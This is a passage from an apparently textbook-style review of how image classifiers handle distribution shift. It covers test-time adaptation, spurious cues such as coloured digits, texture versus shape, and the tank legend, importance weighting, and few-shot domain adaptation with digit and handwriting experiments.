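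These figures are somewhat favourable, because Rusak and colleagues chose learning rates and stopping points using labelled images from four held-out corruptions, two of which, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, resemble corruptions in the test. Someone facing an unknown shift would not have such images. Self-learning also barely helped a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 0% to 0.13%, about the level of guessing. ImageNet-A was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, so the model had no correct predictions to learn from.

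### A new writer, without labels

Handwriting suits these methods, because a writer rarely produces just one character. Adaptation to a new collection, as in DRA-HTR, draws on many untranscribed pages and further training. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, wanted a network that adjusts to a new person from a few dozen characters. (This is Marvin Zhang, not Richard Zhang, who proposed the antialiasing method.)

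Zhang (2020), in *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift*, gives the example of a character that could be a 2 with a loop or an "a" with a hook on top. A network without adaptation classified it as a 2. The adaptive network correctly changed its classification to "a" when given 50 unlabelled characters from the same writer, including other 2s and "a"s, but two characters were not enough. In Zhang's explanation, the larger sample shows that this person writes 2s without loops, so a looped character is more likely to be an "a".

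Tent starts from a network that has trained in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues instead make adaptation part of the training:

1. The program picks one writer from the training set and draws a batch of that writer's characters.
2. It adapts the network to the batch without looking at the labels.
3. It then uses the labels to compute the loss of the adapted network on the same characters.
4. It changes the original weights, and the adaptation procedure if that has weights of its own, so that the loss after adaptation falls. Then it moves on to another writer.

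For a new writer, the program does only the unlabelled adaptation, then classifies the characters. The training data must record who wrote each character, as many collections do.

This overcomes a limit of ordinary classifiers, which cannot distinguish a continental 1 from an American 7 of the same shape. If the rest of the page contains barred 7s, a classifier that also takes it as input might label the unbarred figure a 1. In the notation of the first section, the inputs Q(x) then carry information about the labelling rule Q(y | x). Zhang and colleagues point out that adaptation without labels cannot help when the inputs carry no such information.

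Across the image benchmarks, which included corrupted photographs and handwriting, accuracy was 1 to 4 points higher than with earlier methods. The simplest version, based on batch normalisation, was often the best. The looped "a" is a single example of what is possible, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### When adaptation without labels fails

All these methods treat a batch as a sample of one new distribution, and they fail when it is a poor sample. The batch may be too small, as with the two characters or with fewer than eight photographs and no stored statistics, or its images may not share a shift. Images from a fixed camera in a sandstorm do share one, unlike those sent to a website that accepts anybody's photographs. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions of ImageNet-C so that each batch contained many kinds, recomputing the statistics lowered a ResNet-50's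 error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Networks without batch normalisation had an error of about 57% in the same test.

Normalising a batch with its own statistics can do harm when the mix of classes changes. Suppose a channel gives 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.4, so cats become +1 and dogs −1. In a batch with 90% cats, the mean is 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.24, so cats become +0.33 and dogs −3. In a batch with only cats, every value becomes 0 and the channel no longer indicates that the animals are cats. The normalisation treats a change in the labels as if it were a change in the images. Mixing in the stored statistics reduces this effect but also weakens the correction when the images really have changed. A digit reader can have the same problem with a page of birth years, which contains many 1s and 9s.

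Successive shifts are particularly risky for methods that keep learning. Recomputed statistics depend only on the current batch, so a bad batch doesn't affect later ones. Tent, however, carries γ and β over from one batch to the next. If fog is followed by darkness, the network starts processing the dark images with γ and β tuned for fog, and its mistakes on them affect the next update. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, lists this accumulation of errors among the weaknesses of entropy minimisation. Gradual change is easier to handle, according to earlier work that Rusak and colleagues cite, presumably because the network's predictions are still mostly right at each step.

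Later methods try to limit the damage. EATA skips images whose predictions have high entropy, since learning from them can lower accuracy, and penalises large departures from the original weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes SAR as looking for parameter values at which small changes hardly affect the entropy. These safeguards add hyperparameters, and choosing them well again takes labelled data.

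Without labels it is also hard to notice a failure. Tent lowers entropy by design, so a drop in entropy doesn't show whether accuracy rose, as it did for the house-number network on MNIST, or fell, as it did for the MNIST network on house numbers. One method, AETTA, estimates accuracy without labels by checking how often a network's answers agree when random units are switched off, but a network can be consistently wrong. A more direct check is to label a small random sample of the target images and compare accuracy before and after adaptation. A sample of 200 would have been ample to reveal the rise from 71% to 80% if both versions had classified the same images and few correct answers had become wrong.

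## Cues that predict the label only in the training set

Adapting without labels works only if the network already uses features that indicate the right answer on the new images. Some networks depend on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the target distribution. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a photo collection in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A CNN can get a low error on these photos by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

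Ordinary training does nothing to prevent a network from relying on these cues. Any feature that raises the probability of the correct label lowers the average loss, whatever the reason for its association with the label. Testing on images from the same source doesn't reveal this reliance.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues made a version of MNIST in which the effect of a spurious cue can be calculated. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. For each image, their program takes three steps:

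1. It gives the image the label 0 if the digit is 0–4 and 1 if it is 5–9.
2. It flips this label with a probability of 25%, which gives the final label.
3. It colours the digit green for a final label of 0 and red for 1, but swaps the colours with a probability of 20% in one training set, 10% in a second training set and 90% in the target set.

The shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time in both the training and target data. Colour predicts it 85% of the time on average in the training data, but only 10% of the time in the target data.

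If a cue agrees with the label with probability q, the lowest average loss that a classifier can get from it is

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The training loss is 0.56 using shape alone and 0.42 using colour alone, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A learner limited to one cue therefore uses colour, and its accuracy on the target data is 10%. Using both cues lowers the loss to 0.35 but doesn't change any predictions, because when shape and colour disagree in the training data, the label that matches the colour is right 65% of the time. The best combined classifier therefore always follows colour.

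Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, and it reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% on the target. Shape and colour together allow at most 85% accuracy in training, so the network must have memorised some training labels. A network given only grey digits reached 73.0% on the target. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) confirms that these were small fully connected networks, not CNNs, but the calculation applies to any learner that minimises average loss.

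### How many new images it takes

Suppose someone adds n labelled target images to N source images and trains on all of them. Colour stops being the better single cue when

0.85N + 0.10n < 0.75(N + n), or n > (0.10/0.65)N ≈ 0.154N.

With 50,000 old images, the learner needs about 7,700 new ones to switch to shape. Target accuracy stays at 10% until that point, then jumps to 75% while source accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports that the original training sets had 30,000 images each, which would raise the number of new images needed to about 9,200.

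The recovered share after the switch is 81%, because the ceiling accuracy is 90%. A model trained on plentiful target data would reach that ceiling by reversing the colour cue, which is wrong 90% of the time in the target data. A model trained on the mixture does this only when colour is right less than 25% of the time overall, which takes more than 4N (200,000) new images.

A learner that combines colour and shape optimally switches from colour to shape at the same point as a learner that must choose one of them, because colour outweighs shape exactly when it is right more than 75% of the time. The combining learner's predicted probabilities start to change earlier, though, and a real network would probably switch less abruptly. If something in the image, such as the tint of the paper, shows whether it is old or new, the learner can read colour one way on old images and the opposite way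 on new ones, so it needs no particular ratio of new images to old.

Giving the new images more weight also helps. If each counts k times in the loss, the condition becomes n > 0.154N/k, so with k = 100 about 77 new images are enough. That many is plenty for choosing between two known cues, since colour would predict the label correctly on about 8 of the 77 and shape on about 58. But a network with thousands of parameters can fit the 77 images in many other ways, including by memorising them all.

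The result also depends heavily on the 25% label noise. If a spurious cue is right with probability a in the source and b in the target, and a reliable cue is right with probability r in both, the threshold is

n/N = (a − r)/(r − b).

If shape predicted the label 84% of the time (r = 0.84), the number of new images needed would fall from 15.4% to 1.4% of the original training set. If shape were right 99% of the time, as it nearly is on ordinary MNIST, colour would never be the better cue and no new images would be needed. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that most image classifiers learn labels that people assigned by looking at the images, so the correct label for an image is usually stable and minimising average loss has a good chance of working.

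They also show that a network can be trained without target images if it is known which training set each image came from. Their method adds a penalty when the best scaling of the network's score differs between the training sets. The best score for a cue is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of images in which the cue agrees with the label. For colour, this score is 1.4 in one set and 2.2 in the other, but for shape it is 1.1 in both. A network trained with this penalty reached 66.9% accuracy on the target. The method needs data separated by origin, which the standard MNIST sets are not, because their makers deliberately mixed the writers.

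### When the easier cue wins

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network does not always prefer the reliable cue when that cue predicts the training labels better, although the calculation suggests it should. They made images with an MNIST digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to classify every image.

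Shah and colleagues tested which half of an image a network used when one half showed a digit and the other a photograph. They randomly swapped one half at a time between test images. Accuracy fell to chance when they swapped the digits but did not change when they swapped the photographs. The network had learned to use only the digit, which is much easier to classify. In other tests on artificial data, they defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. Networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when it was less accurate than the others.

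One likely reason is that an image influences training less as the network becomes more confident in its correct label. Its influence on the correct class's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class, so an image at 99% has a fiftieth of the influence of one at 50%. If the network quickly reaches 99% on most images by using the digit, those images contribute little to learning what cars and trucks look like. This doesn't fully explain the cases where the simple feature is less accurate, since the images it gets wrong should still have a large influence.

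*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the network depends mainly on the feature that allows this, however many other, more complex features are available. But simple features are not always spurious, and *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) points out that in some datasets they are the best ones to use.

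Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine simplicity and accuracy in one account. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels. The cost of a rule p for N images is

cost = C(p) + N · D(p),

where C(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label due to the rule's inaccuracy. A complex, reliable rule becomes cheaper than a simple, spurious one when

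N > (C(reliable) − C(spurious)) / (D(spurious) − D(reliable)).

For example, if the reliable rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per label, the learner switches to it at 20,000 images. When both rules predict the training labels equally well, as in the images of digits and vehicles, the reliable rule saves nothing per label, so no amount of similar data causes a switch.

On this account, more data can also do harm. Marty and colleagues added small watermarks to coloured digits, using a different set of patterns for each source. A learner that memorises the patterns can identify an image's source and therefore how reliable its colour is as a cue. Memorising them is worthwhile only with a lot of data, and the resulting rule may fail on a source with new patterns. They report that trained networks went through the sequence of rules that the theory predicts. This result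 is encouraging, but the benchmark is partly artificial, and C(p) would be hard to estimate for an ordinary set of photographs.

### Surface statistics

Nobody chooses the cues in real photographs. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, tested whether CNNs depend on statistical properties of images that hardly matter to people. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, in which the low frequencies carry the broad shapes and the high frequencies carry the fine detail. Jo and Bengio made one version of CIFAR-10 by removing the high frequencies, which left roughly 37% of the waves, and another by removing a random 10% of the waves. They judged from example images that people could still recognise the objects easily, but did not test this on people.

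The table gives the test error of a 200-layer CNN trained on each version.

| Training images | Error on ordinary photographs (%) | Error without high frequencies (%) | Error without random waves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Without high frequencies | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Without random waves | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three versions | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Removing the fine detail more than quadrupled the error of the network trained on ordinary photographs. A network trained without the detail had an error of only 7.1% on images with the detail removed, so the task does not require it. That network also did well on ordinary photographs, because it had to learn from the broad shapes, which ordinary photographs also contain. The network trained on ordinary photographs had evidently come to depend on the fine detail as well.

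Making the network deeper helped very little. A 92-layer version had an error of 25.8% without the high frequencies. The effect was smaller on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where the same test raised the 200-layer network's error from 1.9% to 8.3%. Some of these losses may come from outdated normalisation averages rather than from the choice of features, but Jo and Bengio did not test the two separately.

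Training on all three versions recovered about 99% of the accuracy lost when high frequencies were removed, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Jo and Bengio doubt that the network had learned anything more abstract. They think it had probably gained only superficial robustness to these particular filters, and that another filter might cause a new drop in accuracy. Superficial robustness may be enough for someone who knows what the target images look like, but it required a filtered copy of every training image.

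### Texture or shape

The best-known claim about which cues CNNs use comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 classes. The shape share is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

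When pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue. The share was 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These figures exclude answers that matched neither cue, which were a substantial fraction because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the preference for texture to the training data. A network that can combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right ImageNet class in its top five answers 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small patches evidently predict the labels well, so a network can reach a low loss without learning much about whole objects. When the researchers repainted every training image in the style of a random painting, texture no longer predicted the class.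 A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%, which shows that convolution does not prevent a network from using shape.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) also found that replacing convolution with self-attention hardly changed the preference. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, go further and deny that there is an inherent texture bias. They have three objections to the pictures with conflicting cues:

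- The texture in these pictures also carries colour and pieces of outline.
- It fills the background as well as the object, so there is more of it than of the shape.
- People chose their answers by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disturb the overall shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disturb local shape as well. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping the main edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images in 16 classes. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

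| | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (modern CNN) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (transformer, trained with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

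These results are compatible with those of Geirhos and colleagues because the conflict test measures which cue a network follows when cues disagree, while the suppression test measures how much its accuracy depends on each cue. Suppose a network gives texture a weight of 2 and shape a weight of 1. When the cues conflict, it always follows texture, so its shape share is 0%. When the texture disappears, it classifies by shape alone, and its accuracy may not fall at all.

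The two groups also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the shapes of parts as local shape. A network that recognises a car from its wheels could therefore be biased towards texture under the first definition and towards local shape under the second.

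The shuffling results are still evidence against the strong claim that networks use only texture. Shuffling leaves the surface patterns inside each piece intact, so a network that used only those patterns should have kept most of its accuracy, but the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial edges between the pieces may have reduced the networks' accuracy. Modern training may also have improved accuracy on shuffled images partly because it uses similar alterations.

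The table's columns are harder to compare with each other. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape information, so a network could easily lose more accuracy in the shuffled test just because that alteration is stronger. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that the basic ResNet-50 relies on local shape much more than people do and on texture somewhat more.

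When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images, they found that the networks relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in satellite images, where fields and housing have distinctive surfaces. Neither cue is spurious in itself, and texture becomes spurious only if it changes in the target data. Burgert and colleagues also cite work showing that neither a texture bias nor a shape bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

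### The tank detector

Many accounts of spurious cues begin with a story about the US Army that probably never happened, according to Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In the story, researchers trained a network to find tanks in photographs. It passed every test, but it had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the pictures with tanks were taken on a different day from those without. Gwern collected dozens of versions. They differ on the decade, the country, the weather and whether the tanks were real, and none can be traced to a report of the experiment.

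The tank story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in the early 1960s. He suggested that a network for detecting tanks might have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody is known to have shown that it had. Gwern thinks the talk was about a system by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose image processing seems to have removed differences in overall brightness anyway.

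Gwern also argues that dataset bias is real but exaggerated in the story. Modern training usually normalises brightness and varies it at random, and large datasets with many classes leave few shortcuts that work across the whole dataset. Researchers can also plot which parts of an image affect the answer. He argues that if the problem were common and severe, people would have plenty of real examples of useless systems to cite instead of a legend. He cites a study in which a car detector's score (not a CNN's) fell from 57% to 36% when the detector was moved between datasets, a large loss but far from total failure.

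Networks seem unlikely to fail completely on broadly collected photographs. On Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet pictures, for instance, they lost accuracy but kept most of it. Complete failure is harder to rule out for narrow datasets, whose pictures may all come from a single lab or hospital. Some tumour detectors in Miller and colleagues' tests did no better than guessing at a new hospital, and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites pneumonia detectors that relied on a hospital's metal markers in X-rays. The lack of well-known failures is weak evidence that they are rare, since organisations have little reason to publish their own.

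One of Gwern's examples closely resembles the legend. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a plot of the image regions it used showed that it was classifying by the bubbles instead of the insects. Photographing the insects in random order would have prevented this.

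### Reliable features the network already has

A network that gives wrong answers because of a spurious cue may still have learned the reliable feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images that place land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They trained ResNet-50s on versions that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on all four combinations of bird and background. The table gives the lowest accuracy among these four groups.

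| Training images with a matching background (%) | Lowest accuracy with backgrounds (%) | Lowest accuracy on plain grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100 | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background classified the birds well when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird and for the background. If a water background adds 3 points for "water bird" and a land bird subtracts 2, the total is 1 and the network wrongly answers "water bird", although it has recognised the land bird correctly.

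These networks had first trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned features of birds before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on pairs of images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed one of a harder pair of classes: the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. When the halves matched in every training image, the networks' predictions did not depend on the bottom half, and they were wrong for every image in at least one of the groups with mismatched halves. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the networks' internal features, using labelled images in which the top half was uninformative. This classifier identified the bottom half accurately for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks.

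The linear classifier came close to the best possible accuracy for all three pairs when as few as 1% of the training images had mismatched halves. It did about as well on coloured digits. This fits the loss calculation, in which using shape as well as colour lowers the loss from 0.42 to 0.35 even though the answers still follow colour. Training can therefore favour learning a feature that rarely decides the network's answers.

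The number of new labelled images needed may therefore be much smaller than 15% of the number of old ones. If the network has already learned the reliable feature, the new images are needed only to adjust the weight given to it, which can be done by retraining the last layer alone. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested this on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that the retrained networks remained susceptible to spurious cues. If the spurious cue was perfect in training and the reliable feature is hard to learn, as with the cars and trucks, the network has to learn the reliable feature from the new images.

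## How much accuracy a given number of new labelled examples restores

When a network lacks the features it needs, it has to learn them from the new images. The number of images required varies widely. In one experiment, training on ten labelled digits removed almost half of a network's errors, but in another, about a thousand labelled photographs made hardly any difference. The number depends partly on how much weight the new images have in training.

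### A hundred new images among sixty thousand

Suppose someone adds 100 labelled digits from a new scanner to the 60,000 training digits of MNIST and trains a network from scratch on the combined set. Training minimises the average loss over all images, counting each equally, so the new images carry 100/60,100, or 0.17%, of the weight. With random batches of 128 images, about four batches in five contain no new images.

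A small weight does not by itself stop the network from learning the new images. Suppose a change to the network lowers the loss on each new image by 1 and raises the loss on each old image by ε. The average loss falls if

100 × 1 > 60,000 × ε, or ε < 0.0017.

If nothing in the old data resembles the new digits, learning them may barely affect performance on the old ones, and the network can fit both. The new images also start with a larger share of the loss than of the weight, because the network gets them wrong. If the average loss is 0.01 on the old images and 1 on the new ones, the new ones account for 100 of a total loss of 700, or 14%. Dilution does the most harm when the old and new images push the network in opposite directions, as they did over colour in the coloured-digit calculation.

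Counting each new image 600 times would give the two sets equal influence, but the network would then depend heavily on the 100 new images, including whatever is peculiar to them.

### The best weight in theory

Ben-David and colleagues analysed this trade-off in *A theory of learning from different domains*, published in 2010. Let n(T) be the number of labelled target examples and n(S) the number of source examples. The learner minimises

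α × (average error on the target examples) + (1 − α) × (average error on the source examples),

where α is the weight on the target. For problems with two classes, and leaving out a term for estimating the distance between the distributions from samples, they prove that with high probability

target error ≤ lowest possible target error + K √(α²/n(T) + (1 − α)²/n(S)) + 2(1 − α)A.

The lowest possible target error is that of the best classifier the learner could have produced. K grows with the learner's capacity to fit arbitrary data. A is the sum of two quantities:

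- Half the distance between the distributions. To measure this distance, take any two classifiers that the learner could produce, and compare how often they disagree with each other on source images and on target images. The distance is twice the largest such difference.
- The lowest combined error, on source and target together, that any single classifier can reach. It is large when the two sets need different labelling rules.

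The square-root term covers errors due to chance. It shrinks as the samples grow, and for samples of a given size it is smallest when every example has equal weight. The last term covers the error added by using source data. It grows with the distance and with the weight on the source, and adding more source images does not reduce it.

Writing D for K/(2A) and treating K as constant, the bound is lowest at

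α = n(T)/(n(T) + n(S)) × (1 + n(S)/√(D²(n(T) + n(S)) − n(T) n(S)))

while n(T) is below D², and at α = 1 from then on. The table applies this to 60,000 old images and an invented value of 1,000 for D².

| New images | Weight if all images count equally (%) | Best weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 9.8 |
| 900 | 1.5 | 35 |
| 1,000 or more | 1.6 or more | 100 |

With 100 new images, each should count about nine times as much as an old one, far less than the 600 times that would give the two sets equal total weight. With 1,000, the learner should ignore the old images. If the distributions are identical and one classifier fits both perfectly, A is zero and every image should count equally.

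The formula is more useful for showing how the error bound changes with its inputs than for calculating the bound's value. For Mehlig's digit network, whose capacity is roughly equal to its number of adjustable parameters (44,000), the bound would be far above 100%. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the error, so the old images may still help even where it gives them no weight. For example, they may teach the network to detect strokes and corners, which it can keep doing regardless of what it later learns about the new digits.

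### Why extra weight can lose its effect

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each example by a chosen factor w. The theory assumes that changing these factors changes the classifier. Byrd and Lipton questioned this for large networks in their 2019 paper *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*

Weighting a training example by w changes its influence on the score of its correct class from 1 − p to w(1 − p), where p is the probability of that class. Large networks can usually fit every training example, which brings p close to 1 for all of them. A new image with a weight of 600 and p = 0.9999 then has the same influence as an old image with a weight of 1 and p = 0.94. The weight makes the network fit the new image sooner, but it has little effect once the network has fitted both.

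If a linear classifier can separate the classes, ordinary gradient descent gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary is the same whatever positive weights the training examples are given.

Byrd and Lipton found a similar pattern in CNNs that learned to tell cats from dogs. Weighting some examples up to 256 times as heavily as others had a clear effect early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. Penalising large network parameters and using batch normalisation each restored some of the effect, but randomly switching off units during training did not. Someone who weights new images more heavily may therefore see little benefit unless training stops early or the network cannot fit all the training examples. Weighting still has an influence when the old and new images conflict, for example when the same shape has a different label in each set.

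Fine-tuning also avoids the dilution, by training the network on the old images first and then on the new ones alone. The number of training steps in the second stage determines how far the network moves from what it learned in the first.

### A thousand photographs with hardly any effect

Recht and colleagues added about 1,000 of the 2,000 images in their rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, balanced across the ten classes, to the 50,000 original training images. They trained a VGG16 network on the combined set and tested it on the other half of the new images. Two runs with different random halves gave accuracies of 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images.

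The gains are two to five more correct answers on about 1,000 test images, and the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points. Chance differences between training runs are about as large as the gains. Another copy of the same network scored 85.3% on the full new set without training on any of it.

The recovered share needs a ceiling, and nobody has trained a comparable network on plentiful images of the new kind. A floor is still available, because no ceiling can be higher than 100%. With a perfect classifier as the ceiling, the recovered share is the fraction of errors that the new examples removed:

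minimum recovered share = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before).

Here the share is 1 to 3%. Using the network's 93.6% accuracy on the old test set as a rough stand-in for the ceiling would raise it only to between 2 and 6%.

Recht and colleagues suggest that either there is no large distribution shift between the old and new images, or the network cannot learn the new distribution. They trained ResNets on 3,200 images to tell the old test images from the new ones. The best was right for 53.1% of 800 further images, which is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing and supports the first explanation. But if the two sets are nearly the same, it is odd that the network's accuracy differs by almost nine points between them.

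Both findings make sense if the new set contains the same kinds of images as the old one but a larger share of hard ones. VGG16 misclassifies 6.4% of the old test images and 15.1% of the new ones. If these are the hard images and the sets differ in no other way, the best any program could do at telling the two sets apart is to label every hard image new and every easy one old, and it would be right only about 54% of the time. The ResNets came close to that.

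The same assumption explains why 1,000 new images did so little. Recht and colleagues found that held-out parts of the original training set are about as hard as the old test set, so the 50,000 training images should already include about 3,200 hard ones. The new images would add about 150 more, an increase of 5%. Giving the new images extra weight in training would probably not have helped much, since most of the networks they tested already fit all their training images.

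### Ten digits with a large effect

Experiments with handwritten digits, where the shift is much easier to see, gave the opposite result. *Unified Deep Supervised Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (Motiian, Piccirilli and colleagues, 2017) and *Few-Shot Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Motiian, Jones and colleagues, 2017), both from the same group, measured accuracy after adding only a few labelled target digits per class. Both papers used MNIST and USPS, a set of 16-by-16-pixel digits from American mail, and the second also used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

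The researchers used a small CNN with two convolutional layers, of 6 and 16 filters. For transfers between MNIST and USPS, they drew 2,000 images from MNIST and 1,800 from USPS. They trained the network on the source, picked the labelled target digits at random, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The simplest way to use the labelled target digits was to fine-tune the network on them. The researchers also proposed two methods that train on source and target digits together.

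The earlier method, CCSA, works on pairs of one source digit x and one target digit x′. Let g(x) be the features that the network computes for x. If the two digits have the same label, the method adds to the loss

½ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²,

which pulls their features together. If the labels differ, it adds

½ max(0, m − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖)²,

which pushes the features apart until the distance between them reaches m. A source 7 and a target 7 thus come to look alike inside the network, while a source 7 and a target 1 do not.

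Pairing also counteracts dilution. Ten target digits and 2,000 source digits form 20,000 pairs, each containing a target digit. But the pairs still contain only ten examples of the new handwriting, so the network cannot learn from them any variation that those ten digits lack.

The later method, FADA, replaces the fixed distances with a second network:

1. The digit network trains on the source.
2. The program forms equal numbers of four kinds of pair. The two digits have either the same label or different labels, and they come either both from the source or one from each set.
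3. The second network learns to tell the four kinds apart from the digit network's features.
4. The digit network trains to classify digits correctly and, at the same time, to make the mixed pairs indistinguishable from the source-only pairs with the same relation between labels. The program then alternates between updating the two networks.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns use the floor from the CIFAR-10 experiment because neither paper reports the accuracy of a network trained on many target digits.

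| Source → target | Before | Fine-tuning, 1 per class | Fine-tuning, 7 per class | FADA, 1 per class | FADA, 7 per class | Minimum share, fine-tuning with 7 | Minimum share, FADA with 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 65.4 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 94.4 | 67 | 84 |
| USPS → MNIST | 58.6 | 72.6 | 84.0 | 81.1 | 91.5 | 61 | 79 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 60.1 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 87.2 | 38 | 68 |
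| SVHN → USPS | 66.0 | 69.4 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 87.5 | 38 | 63 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 20.3 | 29.7 | 39.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 | 24 | 34 |
| USPS → SVHN | 15.3 | 19.9 | 25.6 | 27.5 | 42.9 | 12 | 33 |

Fine-tuning on only ten labelled digits removed 49% of the errors when a network trained on MNIST was applied to USPS, but only about 5% when a network trained on USPS was applied to house numbers. The minimum share understates recovery most where the ceiling is low, and the ceiling is probably well below 100% for a small CNN given house numbers at 16 by 16 pixels. Even so, accuracies of 43 to 47% leave plenty of room for improvement. The house numbers vary in colour, font and background, and seven examples per class can cover only a little of that variety.

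The first few labels had the largest effect. With CCSA, one labelled USPS image per class raised accuracy by 19.6 points, and the next seven per class together added 7.8. Accuracy did not rise between six and eight images per class.

The choice of method mattered about as much as the number of labels. FADA with one labelled digit per class was more accurate than fine-tuning with seven per class in two of the six transfers, and at most three points less accurate in the others. Unlabelled images can also substitute for labelled ones. The best earlier method in the comparison used all the target images without labels and reached 92.5% on USPS and 90.8% on MNIST, about the same as FADA with four or five labelled digits per class.

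These gains may be larger than a typical user would see. A network trained on only 2,000 MNIST digits starts with low accuracy, and more source digits might have removed some of the same errors that the target digits did. The developers of two of the methods ran the comparison, and the accuracy of fine-tuning depends on settings such as when training stops.

### A few lines from a new writer

Kohút and Hradiš (2023), in *Finetuning Is a Surprisingly Effective Domain Adaptation Baseline in Handwriting Recognition*, fine-tuned more carefully. They started with a handwriting recognition model trained on about 379,000 lines by several thousand writers, mostly in Czech and from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and adapted it to 19 new writers in various European languages and scripts. Before adaptation, the character error rate (CER) for these writers averaged 5.2% and ranged from 0.6%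 to 14.5%.

For each run, Kohút and Hradiš drew 512 lines by one writer and kept half for testing. From the other half they formed sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 lines, with each set containing all the smaller ones. They did this ten times per writer, for a total of 1,710 fine-tunings.

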